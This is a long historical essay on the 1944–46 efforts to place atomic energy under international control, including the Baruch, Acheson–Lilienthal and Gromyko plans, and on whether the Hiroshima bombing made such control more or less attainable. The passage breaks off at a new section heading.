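# Hiroshima as a warning shot: demonstrated catastrophe and proposals for international control

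## What was proposed between 1944 and 1946, and what became of it?

"International control" of atomic energy was the 1940s name for placing atomic materials, plants and weapons under an international body with powers of inspection or ownership. The United States proposed a plan of this kind to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, ten months after it had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs. The Soviet Union responded five days later with a very different plan. The two governments never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949. People who work on the governance of artificial intelligence now study the episode as a precedent, partly to learn whether governments must see a catastrophe before they will consider giving up so much power.

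### From the secret project to the Commission

Britain began the first concerted effort to build an atomic bomb, then moved its experts into the much larger American programme, the Manhattan Project (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The two allies hid the work from the Soviet Union, but Soviet spies at the Los Alamos laboratory kept Moscow informed. In 1944 Niels Bohr, a physicist involved in the project, urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviets about it and open talks on control. In June 1945 a committee of project scientists under James Franck warned against a surprise attack on Japan.

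On 16 July 1945 the project's scientists exploded the first atomic device in the New Mexico desert, in a test code-named Trinity. American crews bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. Estimates of the two cities' combined death toll range from about 110,000, in line with American military surveys of the 1940s, to about 210,000, the total that a largely Japanese re-examination reached in the 1970s.

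On 15 November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control of the atomic bomb. They argued that it was more destructive than anything known before, that there was no adequate defence against it, and that no country could keep a monopoly on it. In December the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow and agreed to ask the United Nations to set up a commission. The Americans were surprised by how readily the Soviets accepted, according to *Negotiating International Control*, an official history from the US Department of Energy. The Soviets insisted on one change, that on security matters the commission would answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

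The General Assembly voted unanimously on 24 January 1946 to create the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC). The Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky called it the UN's "first important act" for peace, according to *U.N.O. and Atomic Energy*, a press report archived in Papers Past. The Assembly asked the Commission for specific proposals on exchanging basic science, limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses, removing atomic weapons from national arsenals, and protecting states that complied from states that cheated. The Commission's twelve members were the eleven Security Council countries and Canada.

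### Why a ban alone looked too weak

The UN Atomic Energy Commission could simply have proposed a treaty in which every state promised never to make or use the bomb. Most delegates thought such a promise close to worthless on its own, mainly because peaceful and military production use the same mines, refineries and reactors. The Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) found the two processes "identical and inseparable up to a very advanced state of manufacture". A country with a full civilian industry would therefore already have done most of the work of making a weapon. The delegates judged the last step, the secret assembly of bombs, almost impossible to detect, so control had to stop anyone from stockpiling the nuclear fuel.

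Recent history was another reason to doubt bare promises, though the evidence was mixed. In *The Baruch Plan*, the speech that opened the American case, the financier Bernard Baruch (1946) told the delegates that governments had tried "simple renunciation" before and failed. However, Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, points to the Geneva Protocol of 1925. It outlawed the use of chemical weapons but left states free to own them and had no means of enforcement, yet the major powers largely refrained from using gas in the Second World War. But one side's hidden stock of atomic bombs was more frightening than a hidden stock of gas. The Commission's first chairman, the Australian H. V. Evatt, also noted for the record in July 1946 that an immediate ban would in practice disarm only the United States, since no other country had any bombs.

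Many of the planners doubted that inspectors could police plants that national governments still ran. An inspector catches theft by comparing the material that enters a plant with the material that leaves it. The Commission thought this would work for mines and refineries. It concluded that the method was not yet reliable for plants that separate uranium isotopes or extract plutonium, and that the international agency would have to appoint the managers of those plants itself. An article from the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, describes the 1946 scheme as "an embryo of world government" for this one problem.

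According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, told a closed committee meeting in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. He said that no inspection could guarantee peace and that only cooperation among nations could.

### The three plans of 1946

The most detailed scheme came from five consultants to the US State Department, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. It is known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state who oversaw the work, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own and run every uranium mine, refinery and plant in the world capable of supplying a weapons programme. Nations could keep research laboratories and power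 stations, under the Authority's licence and inspection. The Authority would spread its own plants among many countries so that no single state would hold them all if the system collapsed. The plan favoured the United States at first, letting it go on making bombs after the Authority opened and hand over knowledge and facilities in stages, beginning with raw materials and ending with explosives. In the passage on this transition, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants wrote that after some years nearly everything that gave the United States its preferred position would be gone. They deliberately left out punishment, to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

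Baruch, wary of presenting other men's work, kept most of these proposals but added punishments for violations. Under the Baruch Plan, the Authority would still manage every plant that made bomb material in dangerous quantities, and would inspect and license the rest. His changes on mining are less clear. Zaidi and Dafoe say he handed mining and refining to private industry, but in his speech Baruch put the world's uranium under the Authority's "dominion" and let the form of control vary from deposit to deposit, which would allow private ownership but not guarantee it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system was working and governments had agreed on the penalties for breaking its rules. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory to a survey of uranium deposits at an early stage. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American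 veto, because the United States could withdraw partway through having given up little.

The Soviet Union replied five days later with the Gromyko Plan. *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) reversed the order. States would first promise not to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. No international body would own the mines and plants. Each state would keep its own and punish violators under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would follow, one to arrange exchanges of scientific information and the other to monitor compliance, and the veto would apply to everything they did. Only the United States had weapons to destroy, so it would have disarmed before any inspector had visited a Soviet plant.

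The veto took up more of the debate than ownership did. Under the UN Charter, each of the Security Council's five permanent members can block its decisions, so a great power that built bombs in breach of the treaty could veto its own punishment. Baruch wanted to remove the veto for atomic violations only. He argued that a government that seized an Authority plant on its soil might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that long debates in New York would use up that warning time. Gromyko replied that the great powers had joined the United Nations on the condition that they act unanimously, and that the proposal amounted to rewriting the Charter.

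By the end of the year the gap had narrowed. The Soviets now agreed that inspectors could take day-to-day decisions by majority vote, which left only the veto over punishment in dispute. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that this was worth fighting over, because if a great power broke the treaty, the only sanction that mattered was war, and no voting rule would have stopped the others from threatening it.

### The vote of December 1946 and after

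The UNAEC approved its report on 30 December 1946 by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a cable that the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), sent home that evening. Kihss (1946), who covered the meeting for the *New York Herald Tribune* in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, named the ten: the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. Some secondary accounts misplace or misdate the vote. Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy dates it to 31 December, which was the deadline for sending the report to the Security Council and is the date on the report.

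The Commission decided by simple majority and no member had a veto, so the two abstentions blocked nothing. The Soviet Union had a veto only at the next stage, in the Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe write that observers took the abstentions for an effective veto. That is right politically, because a control system without the Soviet Union would have left out the country most likely to build the next bomb.

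The ten governments also approved less than the newspaper headline suggested. They backed Baruch's proposal that violators be punished without a veto, and they agreed that an international agency must manage the most dangerous plants, but they did not insist that it own the mines. The UN Atomic Energy Commission described its technical findings as elements of a future plan. It left for later the agency's detailed powers, its money and staff, and the timetable for the transition, which would determine when the United States disarmed.

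None of that work produced an agreement. The Security Council took up the report early in 1947, but in the Department of Energy's judgement the Baruch Plan had already failed by then. In June 1948 the Council was debating an American proposal, supported by most of the Commission's members, to suspend the Commission's work. The United States and the Soviet Union had continued their weapons programmes throughout. The Soviet test of August 1949 surprised most American intelligence and military planners, and the United States responded by developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which it tested in November 1952. Zaidi and Dafoe estimate that the world had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

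### Two claims about the bombings

A warning shot here means an event that shows a danger vividly while leaving time to prevent something worse. The term is uncomfortable for an attack that killed more than 100,000 people, and it fits Hiroshima only from the point of view of those who were not there, who still had some time. In March 1946 Acheson's committee assumed that a well-equipped country might arm itself within five years, and seriously doubted that any country apart from Britain and Canada could do so. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than three and a half years later.

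The bombings may have helped or hindered efforts to agree on international control. The enabling claim is that they made control politically possible for the first time. On this view, no American government would have offered to give up such a weapon, and no public would have listened, if the world had not seen what it did to two cities. The failure of the plans does not refute this claim, which requires only that they could get a serious hearing. The hardening claim is that the bombings made governments less willing to trust each other and so less able to agree on control.

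The bombing of Hiroshima could convince an American official that an international body should own the bomb, and also convince Stalin that he needed one himself.

Dates are an important test of the enabling claim. The claim is stronger if officials and the public came to support international control only after August 1945 and cited the ruined cities as their reason, and weaker if ministers already had much the same plans in 1944. The end of the war complicates the comparison, because some of what made people receptive to international control would have existed without Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the reception of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report partly to fear of the weapon, but also to exhaustion after the war, a general mood for founding new international institutions, and the scientists' new prestige.

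The claim that the bombings hardened Soviet and American positions needs evidence that they changed how either government acted. For example, the Soviet bomb programme might have sped up because of the attacks, or American officials might have become less willing to share the secret after seeing the bomb work in war. The bombings would also have to explain the change better than the quarrels over Eastern Europe and Iran or the wartime secrecy do. If Stalin would have refused foreign inspectors anyway, the bombings did little to harden his position.

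The most useful documents for either claim are those that distinguish the bomb's use from its existence. Trinity had already shown that the weapon worked, and every government would eventually have learned that even if no one had dropped one on a city.

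## What did people who knew of the bomb expect its use to do?

In 1944 and 1945 the atomic bomb was a secret, so the few people who knew of it first argued about its political effects in memoranda and private letters. Some expected the effects described by the hardening claim, and others those described by the enabling claim. Their papers are better evidence than most memoirs because they wrote before anyone could know how the bombings or the negotiations would turn out. But several of the best-known statements date from years later, when the speakers had their own part in the war to explain and knew that international control had failed.

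### Bohr's case for an early approach

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and heard about the Anglo-American project when he reached England. He put his views to Roosevelt in a memorandum of 3 July 1944 and added a supplement on 24 March 1945. He published long passages from both in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950).

Bohr believed the American lead would not last. The project, though immense, had turned out smaller than the scientists expected, and they kept finding easier ways to make the explosive materials. By March 1945 he thought any country with large industrial resources might soon make such weapons. The Allies would then have exchanged a few years of advantage for a permanent danger to everyone, including themselves.

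An ordinary treaty would not remove that danger, because states could break it in secret. Bohr thought states would have to share their scientific discoveries and open every major industrial and military undertaking to international supervision. He expected governments to agree to this only in return for a guarantee of their own security.

Bohr also saw this difficulty as an opportunity. Governments that distrusted each other now shared a danger that none could escape alone, which gave them a reason to build confidence. Because the subject was new, they would bring no old grievances to it, and he hoped that success here would help with older disputes. The talks would be useful even before they produced a treaty, since governments could judge each other's sincerity by what each was prepared to give up.

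In the summer of 1944, Bohr warned Roosevelt that the Allies might lose the opportunity if they waited for the war to develop further and for the bomb to be ready. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were still fighting the same enemy, and he expected them to fall out over economic and social questions once they had won.

In March 1945 he explained why a late approach would be much worse than an early one. The Allies had to raise the matter while they could still do it "in a spirit of friendly advice". If they waited, and especially if preparations for an arms race had gone far, their offer might have "the appearance of an attempt at coercion", and he did not think any great nation would give in to that. Terms that a government could treat as an invitation to solve a shared problem before the bomb existed might well seem like a demand if they came afterwards from the only country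 with bombs.

Bohr thought the Americans and the British could open talks with Moscow without describing a bomb or a factory. They would only have to ask what each government would do if physics developed far enough to require exceptional measures, and the physics was common knowledge in outline. He could therefore answer the simplest objection to his plan, that talking to Moscow meant giving the weapon away.

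His approach relied on more than goodwill. He wrote that an understanding could hardly fail to follow once the partners had had time to think about the consequences of refusing. A Soviet official might have seen little difference between that and pressure, since the American lead was the reason to listen in either case. The difference between friendly advice and coercion is one of degree, and it depends on how far the stronger side has already armed.

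Bohr feared delay and secrecy. In the passages he published from his 1944 and 1945 memoranda, he did not predict how governments would react to the bombing of a city. In the first memorandum he set aside what part the weapon might play in the war and assured Roosevelt that an approach to the other powers need not interfere with its military purpose. He ended the second by hoping that people would learn of the bomb and of plans for peaceful cooperation at the same time. In 1950 he recalled urging governments to begin cooperating before any question of using the bomb arose. However, that recollection concerns the timing of cooperation, and he wrote it after the negotiations had failed.

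Bohr's argument therefore only partly supports the hardening claim. By his reasoning, the American offer of June 1946 would have looked coercive even if the United States had only tested a bomb in the desert, because the offer came late and from a country that had armed in secret. It is fair to extend his argument and say that the attacks on Japan could easily have made the offer look more coercive, but he does not make that point in the published passages.

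### The refusal at Hyde Park

Bohr spoke with both Roosevelt and Churchill, as J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, recounted in The New York Review of Books in December 1964. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, described Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt early in 1944 and found him interested. Bohr carried this news to London and met Churchill, but Churchill and his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, squabbled with each other and Bohr hardly got a word in. In August Bohr had a long talk with Roosevelt and came away greatly encouraged.

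A few weeks later, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and initialled *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), a note dated 19 September and named after the British code word for the project. They rejected a suggestion "that the world should be informed" with a view to an international agreement, and insisted on the utmost secrecy. When a bomb was ready, they "might perhaps, after mature consideration" use it against the Japanese, and would warn them that the bombing would continue until they surrendered. Britain and the United States would keep working together after the war. The two leaders also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

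Oppenheimer thought the first of these decisions rested on a "total misunderstanding". Bohr had never proposed telling the world. He wanted Roosevelt, or someone with Roosevelt's authority, to talk privately to Stalin about the dangers ahead and the need for openness between countries. A public announcement would come only after the governments had agreed and worked out what to do, and only if the bomb turned out to exist.

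Oppenheimer was right about the wording, but the misunderstanding may not have changed the outcome. Churchill and Roosevelt were worried that Bohr might leak to the Russians, so they were unlikely to approve a private talk with Stalin. By Oppenheimer's own account, Churchill still opposed telling Stalin anything at the Potsdam conference in July 1945. Churchill would probably have refused the real proposal as firmly as the garbled one, but Roosevelt's view is harder to guess.

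The secrecy was also failing, because Soviet leaders knew from their spies that their allies were building a weapon without telling them. If secrecy caused distrust, as Bohr believed, the Americans and the British were losing Soviet trust in return for very little protection.

Oppenheimer admired Bohr but wrote that nothing he knew of Stalin gave "any shred of hope" that Stalin would have responded. He defended Bohr's plan mainly because it might have weakened Americans' faith in secrecy and in their own power, a much smaller benefit than the one Bohr had in mind.

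Roosevelt had not decided what to do with the weapon. In *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, recorded a conversation with the president on 22 September, three days after Hyde Park. Roosevelt asked whether the United States should actually use the bomb on the Japanese or only threaten to, while testing it at full scale at home. Bush replied that a threat the country could not follow up would have the opposite of the intended effect, and they agreed to leave the question for later. Bush believed Roosevelt had raised it because Bohr had apparently urged a threat against Germany. This account of Bohr's position is second-hand and fits poorly with his own warning about coercion.

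### The Franck Report's two branches

Roosevelt died in April 1945, and Bohr's memoranda went to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, who set up the Interim Committee to advise on the future of atomic energy. The next serious warning came from Chicago, where scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory had finished most of their share of the work. Seven of them, under James Franck, completed a report for Stimson on 11 June. *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) dealt mainly with the use of the bomb, a question Bohr had set aside.

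The Franck Report began by ruling out ways the United States might keep itself safe alone. Secrecy would not work because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts by 1940. The United States could not corner the supply of uranium either, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and almost certainly had some. A larger stockpile would not help much, because an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, perhaps with bombs hidden in American cities beforehand. Apart from an agreement, the only protection the committee could think of was to scatter American industry and city populations across the continent.

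The scientists assumed that other governments would also want an agreement. They wrote that even Russia, which had room to disperse its factories, would shudder at the thought of losing Moscow and Leningrad. They thought only a lack of mutual trust could prevent a treaty, which is why they attached such importance to how the United States first revealed the weapon.

The committee thought that if an agreement was possible, a surprise attack on Japan would be a mistake, because it would destroy the trust on which the agreement depended. The attack would deeply shock the Soviet Union, friendlier allies and neutral countries. The United States would have secretly prepared an indiscriminate weapon and used it without warning, and would then be asking everyone to believe that it wanted such weapons abolished. The committee thought this loss of confidence might outweigh the American lives that the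 bomb saved.

The scientists expected some of the revulsion to come from Americans. The United States had large stocks of poison gas, and polls showed that the public would disapprove of using it on Japan even to shorten the war. They conceded that this aversion was partly irrational, because gas was no crueller than explosives. But they doubted that Americans who understood the bomb would want their country to be the first to use it on civilians.

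The committee thought the case for an early attack was even weaker if no effective agreement was possible, quite apart from any humanitarian concern. It expected an arms race in that case and thought the United States should delay the start as long as possible. It also expected American scientists to learn soon how to turn common isotopes of uranium and thorium into bomb material, which would give the country a substantial stockpile in five or six years. Until they had done so, it was better for rivals not to know for certain that such a bomb could work.

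The committee of Chicago scientists forecast that other nations might take three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level, if the United States kept working hard. Their forecast proved much more accurate than that of General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project and, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *International Control*, thought the Soviets would need twenty years.

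The committee expected the arms race to begin in earnest by the morning after the first demonstration that atomic weapons existed. A test in front of foreign observers would have started it too. The committee acknowledged this, writing that if the prospects for control were poor, even an early demonstration might be against the country's interests. Of its two pessimistic predictions, then, only the loss of trust depends on how the United States revealed the bomb. If the Soviet Union hurried because it had learned that the weapon worked, a harmless explosion might have hurried it as well.

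The committee also saw drawbacks in waiting. Congress might not pay for further work on a weapon that nobody had seen, and leaks might prompt other countries to start their own programs anyway. Other nations might grow suspicious if they found that the Americans had kept developing the bomb in secret. This last point is close to Bohr's, and it makes the pessimistic argument for delay less conclusive than the optimistic argument against surprise.

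Franck and his colleagues still wanted the bomb to shock people. They proposed exploding one in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations, which then meant the wartime alliance. America could then tell the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." The explosion would frighten the witnesses, but they hoped America's restraint would reassure them. They left open using the bomb on Japan later if the United Nations and the American public approved.

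Yoshida and von Hippel (2016) emphasise in *Why the United States Did Not Demonstrate the Bomb's Power* that the audience for this demonstration was the Allies and that its purpose was to prepare for international control after the war. Stimson's scientific advisers answered a different question when they said they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

Those advisers did share one of Bohr's concerns, and recommended that the United States tell Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about its progress before using the bomb and ask how they might all cooperate. The Interim Committee agreed that Truman should inform Stalin at the coming Potsdam conference. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, many of the project's scientists wanted this whether or not they supported Franck, and the committee saw that later cooperation would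 need Soviet confidence. At Potsdam, Truman merely mentioned to Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon. Oppenheimer remarked in The New York Review of Books that this was "carrying casualness rather far".

### The case for using it

Eight weeks before Hiroshima, Arthur Compton, the physicist who directed the Chicago laboratory, passed the Franck Report on to Stimson with a note of his own. In the note, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), he complained that Franck's group had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. He added that if the United States did not use the bomb in this war, the world would have "no adequate warning" of what to expect in the next one. Compton and three colleagues soon repeated the argument in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, siding with those who believed that military use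 would "improve the international prospects".

Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist at Los Alamos who later championed the hydrogen bomb, gave the reasoning at more length in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945). Leo Szilard, also Hungarian-born and a member of Franck's committee, was gathering support for a petition against the bomb's immediate use. In *Szilard Petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) said the petition rested on "purely moral considerations". Teller declined to help. His letter is dated 4 July in one transcription and 2 July in the copy among Oppenheimer's papers.

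Teller saw no chance of outlawing any single weapon. He thought that the more decisive a weapon was, the more certainly somebody would use it in a real conflict, regardless of any treaty. He believed the slim hope of survival lay in abolishing war, which people would attempt only if they understood that the next war would be fatal, and they could not understand this while the bomb was secret. He concluded that the scientists' one duty was to get the facts before the public, and that for this purpose "actual combat use might even be the best thing".

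Teller's line supports the enabling claim less than people who quote it may suppose. He wrote "might", and he thought that agreements on particular weapons would fail. He hoped the bombing would turn people against war, a much larger aim than a treaty on uranium mines. He also changed his mind, as Wellerstein (2012) shows in *Martian perspectives* by quoting the memoirs Teller published more than fifty years later. In them, Teller concluded that the scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent the plan to Truman.

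James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's deputy, came much closer to arguing that use would produce international control. He sat on the Interim Committee and recommended the kind of target it chose, a war plant with workers' houses packed around it. Jennet Conant, his biographer, writes in *Man of the Hour* that his main argument for using the bomb in combat was to prove its "devastating strength" to the world, so that warring nations would see that armed conflict had become too destructive. Another biographer, James Hershberg, describes similar reasoning in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *James Hershberg's Interview* (2017). He says that Conant, Oppenheimer and even Szilard, who had come out against an attack by June 1945, wondered whether governments would give up the necessary sovereignty unless the bomb's use, in the most terrible way possible, had forewarned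 them of a third world war.

Conant's case is stronger than it may sound today. States had rarely handed their most powerful weapons to anyone else, and he was asking them to do so because of a danger that almost nobody had heard of. A few physicists could calculate what a bomb would do to a city, but the voters and legislators who would have to approve the treaty could not.

The Franck committee's forecasts also support Conant's argument. Its members described the first bombs as small and inefficient, and expected that within ten years a bomb weighing less than a ton might destroy over ten square miles of a city. If people were going to believe in the danger only after seeing a city destroyed, it was better for them to see it in 1945, when one country had a couple of bombs, than in 1955, when several countries might have hundreds. One use of the bomb could then prevent a far larger one.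 This argument holds only if nothing short of a destroyed city would have convinced people.

Conant's own experience casts some doubt on that. He watched the Trinity test lying on the desert floor, and the light was so much brighter and longer than he expected that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. In his notes the next day he wrote that his impression of the end of the world was perhaps "only premature". That autumn, after the bombings, he asked Harvard's librarian what it would take to microfilm the records of civilisation and bury them in ten places. The test had already shaken him badly, even though it killed nobody. But he knew what he was looking at, and most people would not have.

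Hershberg asks whether Conant and the others really believed this argument or were rationalising something they knew would happen anyway. Truman was not going to stop a project so near its end, and a scientist who had helped to build the bomb had good reason to hope that some good would come of it. But Conant did not take up international control to excuse Hiroshima, since Bush's memorandum of September 1944 mentions that the two men had recently written to Stimson about control after the war. *Conant Raps Atom Secrecy* (The Harvard Crimson, 1945) reports that he told a Senate subcommittee in November 1945 that international control was the only defence against the bomb. He could have sincerely wanted control and still been wrong, or less than candid, about whether a bombing would bring it closer.

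Conant also gave other reasons in public. The Harvard Crimson's *Conant Warns Of Atom War In Waco Talk* reported that he told students at Baylor University early in 1947 that a warning or demonstration followed by a dud would have badly damaged the effort to make Japan surrender, and that the country had had no bombs to waste. The two explanations are compatible, and he may have held both in 1945. But the hope of international control may have had little influence on the decision, since the wish to end the war quickly was reason enough for most of the officials involved.

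Bohr's views do not fully support either side. Oppenheimer recalled that when Bohr first came to Los Alamos, his first serious question about the bomb was, "Is it really big enough?" *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Meade, 2023) reproduces a talk of May 1964 in which Oppenheimer mentioned the question alongside Bohr's belief that the weapon would change how far the world could tolerate war. On that reading, Bohr needed the bomb to be terrible, because a merely large explosive would have been one more weapon for the powers to compete over and would have given them no common danger to unite against. But he was asking about the size of the threat, which a government could learn from a private talk or a test, and he did not say that anyone had to drop the bomb on a city.

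### Fear or trust, and whose?

Another group expected the bomb to give the United States leverage. James Byrnes, who became secretary of state in July 1945, hoped it would make the Russians "more manageable", a phrase quoted by Hershberg. On 6 June Stimson and Truman agreed that any atomic partnership with Moscow would depend on concessions over Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria, according to the National Security Archive. This was close to the coercion that Bohr had warned against in March. It also made more sense if Groves was right that the American lead would last twenty years, because a lead of three or four years would leave little time for bargaining.

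Stimson had second thoughts. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* of September 1945, a month after the bombings, he advised approaching the Soviets directly. He judged that they would respond more sincerely to a direct approach than to an offer that followed a series of open or implied threats. Bohr had said much the same before the bomb existed.

The historian Martin Sherwin noticed that Franck's committee and Truman's advisers both expected an attack to shock the Russians. They disagreed about how the Soviet government would then respond, and the documents contain very little evidence on that point. None of these writers cites a Soviet source or a comparable case, and they reasoned from their general views of how states behave.

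Franck's committee, Compton and Conant all expected fear to play some part in bringing about international control. The committee thought governments were already afraid enough, or soon would be, because any government that understood the bomb would dread an atomic war. It thought governments lacked trust in each other, and that a surprise attack would destroy what little there was. Compton and Conant thought there was too little fear. In their view, people had no reason to make great sacrifices until they had seen the danger, and they could work out the details of trust afterwards, through inspection and control.

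Franck's committee and Conant drew different lessons from poison gas. The committee took the American public's dislike of gas as a sign that horror could prevent a weapon's use even in a brutal war. Conant told the senators in 1945 that gas had not been used in the war because it was ineffective, and that the ban on it had made no difference. If he was right, revulsion would do little to prevent the use of a weapon as effective as the atomic bomb. People would need a much stronger motive for restraint, and he thought the proven threat of destruction might supply it.

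They also wanted to influence different people. Bohr wanted to persuade heads of government, above all Stalin. Franck's committee was thinking mainly of allied and neutral governments, but also of the American public. Teller wanted to alarm ordinary people everywhere, who would then presumably push their leaders towards peace. That could work in the United States, where the Senate would have to approve a treaty and voters could vote senators out. The Soviet public had no comparable way to press Stalin, however frightened it was.

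An attack could also frighten the United States and the Soviet Union in different ways. Americans had no atomic enemy yet, so their fear would be of the next war, and international control was a plausible way to avoid it. Soviet leaders could fear the next war too, but their more immediate worry was that the United States had the bomb and had just used it. That gave them a reason to arm as well as to negotiate.

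## How much of the 1946 plans existed before Hiroshima?

Before the United States bombed Hiroshima, several people running the American atomic project had proposed international control. They wanted an international body to inspect atomic plants in every country, and two of them had suggested placing it under the United Nations. The president had adopted none of these proposals, and the public knew nothing about them. If the bombings made international control politically possible, they did so mostly by changing how governments treated ideas some officials already held.

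According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, Roosevelt and Vannevar Bush discussed "after-war control" on 9 October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war. They then left the subject alone for almost three years because their main concern was whether the bomb would work.

### The Bush–Conant memorandum

On 22 September 1944 Roosevelt called Bush to the White House, where Lord Cherwell, a British official, was also present. Bush (1944) recorded in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that the president wanted a complete exchange of atomic information with Britain after the war, apparently so that the two countries would use the bomb "jointly or not at all". Bush thought such a close partnership might badly damage relations with the Soviet Union, but he could not say so in front of Cherwell.

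Bush said it to Stimson three days later. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* that day, Bush wrote that he feared Roosevelt meant to keep the weapon in American and British hands and control the peace of the world with it. The Soviets might then make "extraordinary efforts" to build their own in secret, and a clash might follow in perhaps twenty years. Stimson doubted that anyone could hold the president's attention long enough to get to the bottom of the subject, but he thought they should try, if only to complete the record. Bush offered to draft a short statement with James Conant.

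Bush and Conant sent Stimson their memorandum on 30 September. They estimated that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years, and they did not think the United States could corner the world's raw materials. They also warned of far more powerful hydrogen bombs (Burr 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). They proposed that all countries freely exchange their scientific findings and keep only manufacturing and military details secret. An international organisation would oversee the exchange, and its staff would have unimpeded access to atomic laboratories, industrial plants and military facilities throughout the world.

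This was a remarkable recommendation for two senior officials to make in 1944, since it meant letting foreign inspectors into American military sites. But it was only an outline, in which Zaidi and Dafoe find no concrete suggestions beyond exchange and inspection. Bush and Conant did not propose taking ownership of the plants away from national governments, and they had no scheme for giving up the bombs the United States was about to make.

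Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the memorandum to Roosevelt. *Biological Warfare* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes a less direct approach that Bush tried in October. He suggested to Conant that they start with germ weapons, which officials could discuss fairly openly because hardly anyone still expected their large-scale use in the war. Biologists from every country would meet regularly and pool their data on epidemics, which would give them a fair chance of noticing a large secret weapons programme. Bush called this an "entering wedge" because he hoped to propose something similar for the atomic bomb later.

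Wellerstein finds the scheme too optimistic: "An invitation to a conference is not a verification mechanism." A government could run a separate secret programme, staffed by scientists willing to deceive their colleagues abroad. The inspectors Bush and Conant had proposed for atomic energy in September would have partly addressed this objection.

### The Interim Committee puts off a decision

In his 1947 article *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, Stimson published his diary entry on his last talk with Roosevelt, on 15 March 1945, four weeks before the president died. Stimson told him that there were two schools of thought about the project's future after the war. One wanted those who already controlled the project to keep it secret and under their own control. The other wanted international control "based upon freedom both of science and of access". Stimson said the matter had to be settled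 before the first bomb was used, and Roosevelt agreed.

Stimson briefed Truman on 25 April 1945, the day the San Francisco conference on the United Nations Charter opened. He warned that it would be unrealistic to approach any world peace organisation without appreciating the power of the new weapon, and that control would require more thorough rights of inspection than anyone had contemplated. Stimson published his papers on the subject to defend the bombings, but he wrote them months before the bombings took place, so they are good evidence of what he thought at the time.

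The Interim Committee, which Stimson chaired, took up the question in May. Its eight members included Bush, Conant and James Byrnes, whom Truman had sent as his personal representative. Bush and Conant argued for free exchange of information within an international organisation. Byrnes wanted the United States to push ahead on its own as fast as it could. On 1 June the members met industrialists who had worked on the project. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the meeting strengthened the members' belief that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in building the necessary plants. They largely followed Byrnes and tentatively decided that the country should stay ahead while seeking political agreements with Moscow.

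On 6 June Stimson reported the committee's ideas on control to Truman. Every country would make its atomic research public, and an international committee with complete power to inspect would check that they did. He admitted that the plan was imperfect and that the Soviets might refuse it. If they did, he thought the United States could accumulate enough bomb material to avoid being caught helpless. The United States would disclose no secrets until control was in place.

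Two months before Hiroshima, Truman had heard a cabinet member describe international inspection as a possible policy. This counts heavily against any version of the enabling claim in which American officials took up the idea only after they saw the ruins. However, Truman did not adopt the plan, and he and Stimson still wanted political concessions from Moscow in return for any partnership.

Bush and Conant tried again on 19 July, three days after the Trinity test. The notes of the Interim Committee (1945) record that they presented a memorandum on setting up "some mechanism for international control" within the United Nations, which they called a tentative proposal meant only to raise the issue. Only four members attended, because Stimson and Byrnes were at Potsdam, and everyone present, including Bush and Conant, agreed to wait until the full committee could meet after the conference. The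 group spent much of the morning on a bill to regulate atomic energy at home. The question that Stimson had wanted to settle first was still open when the United States bombed Hiroshima eighteen days later.

### The official steps after August

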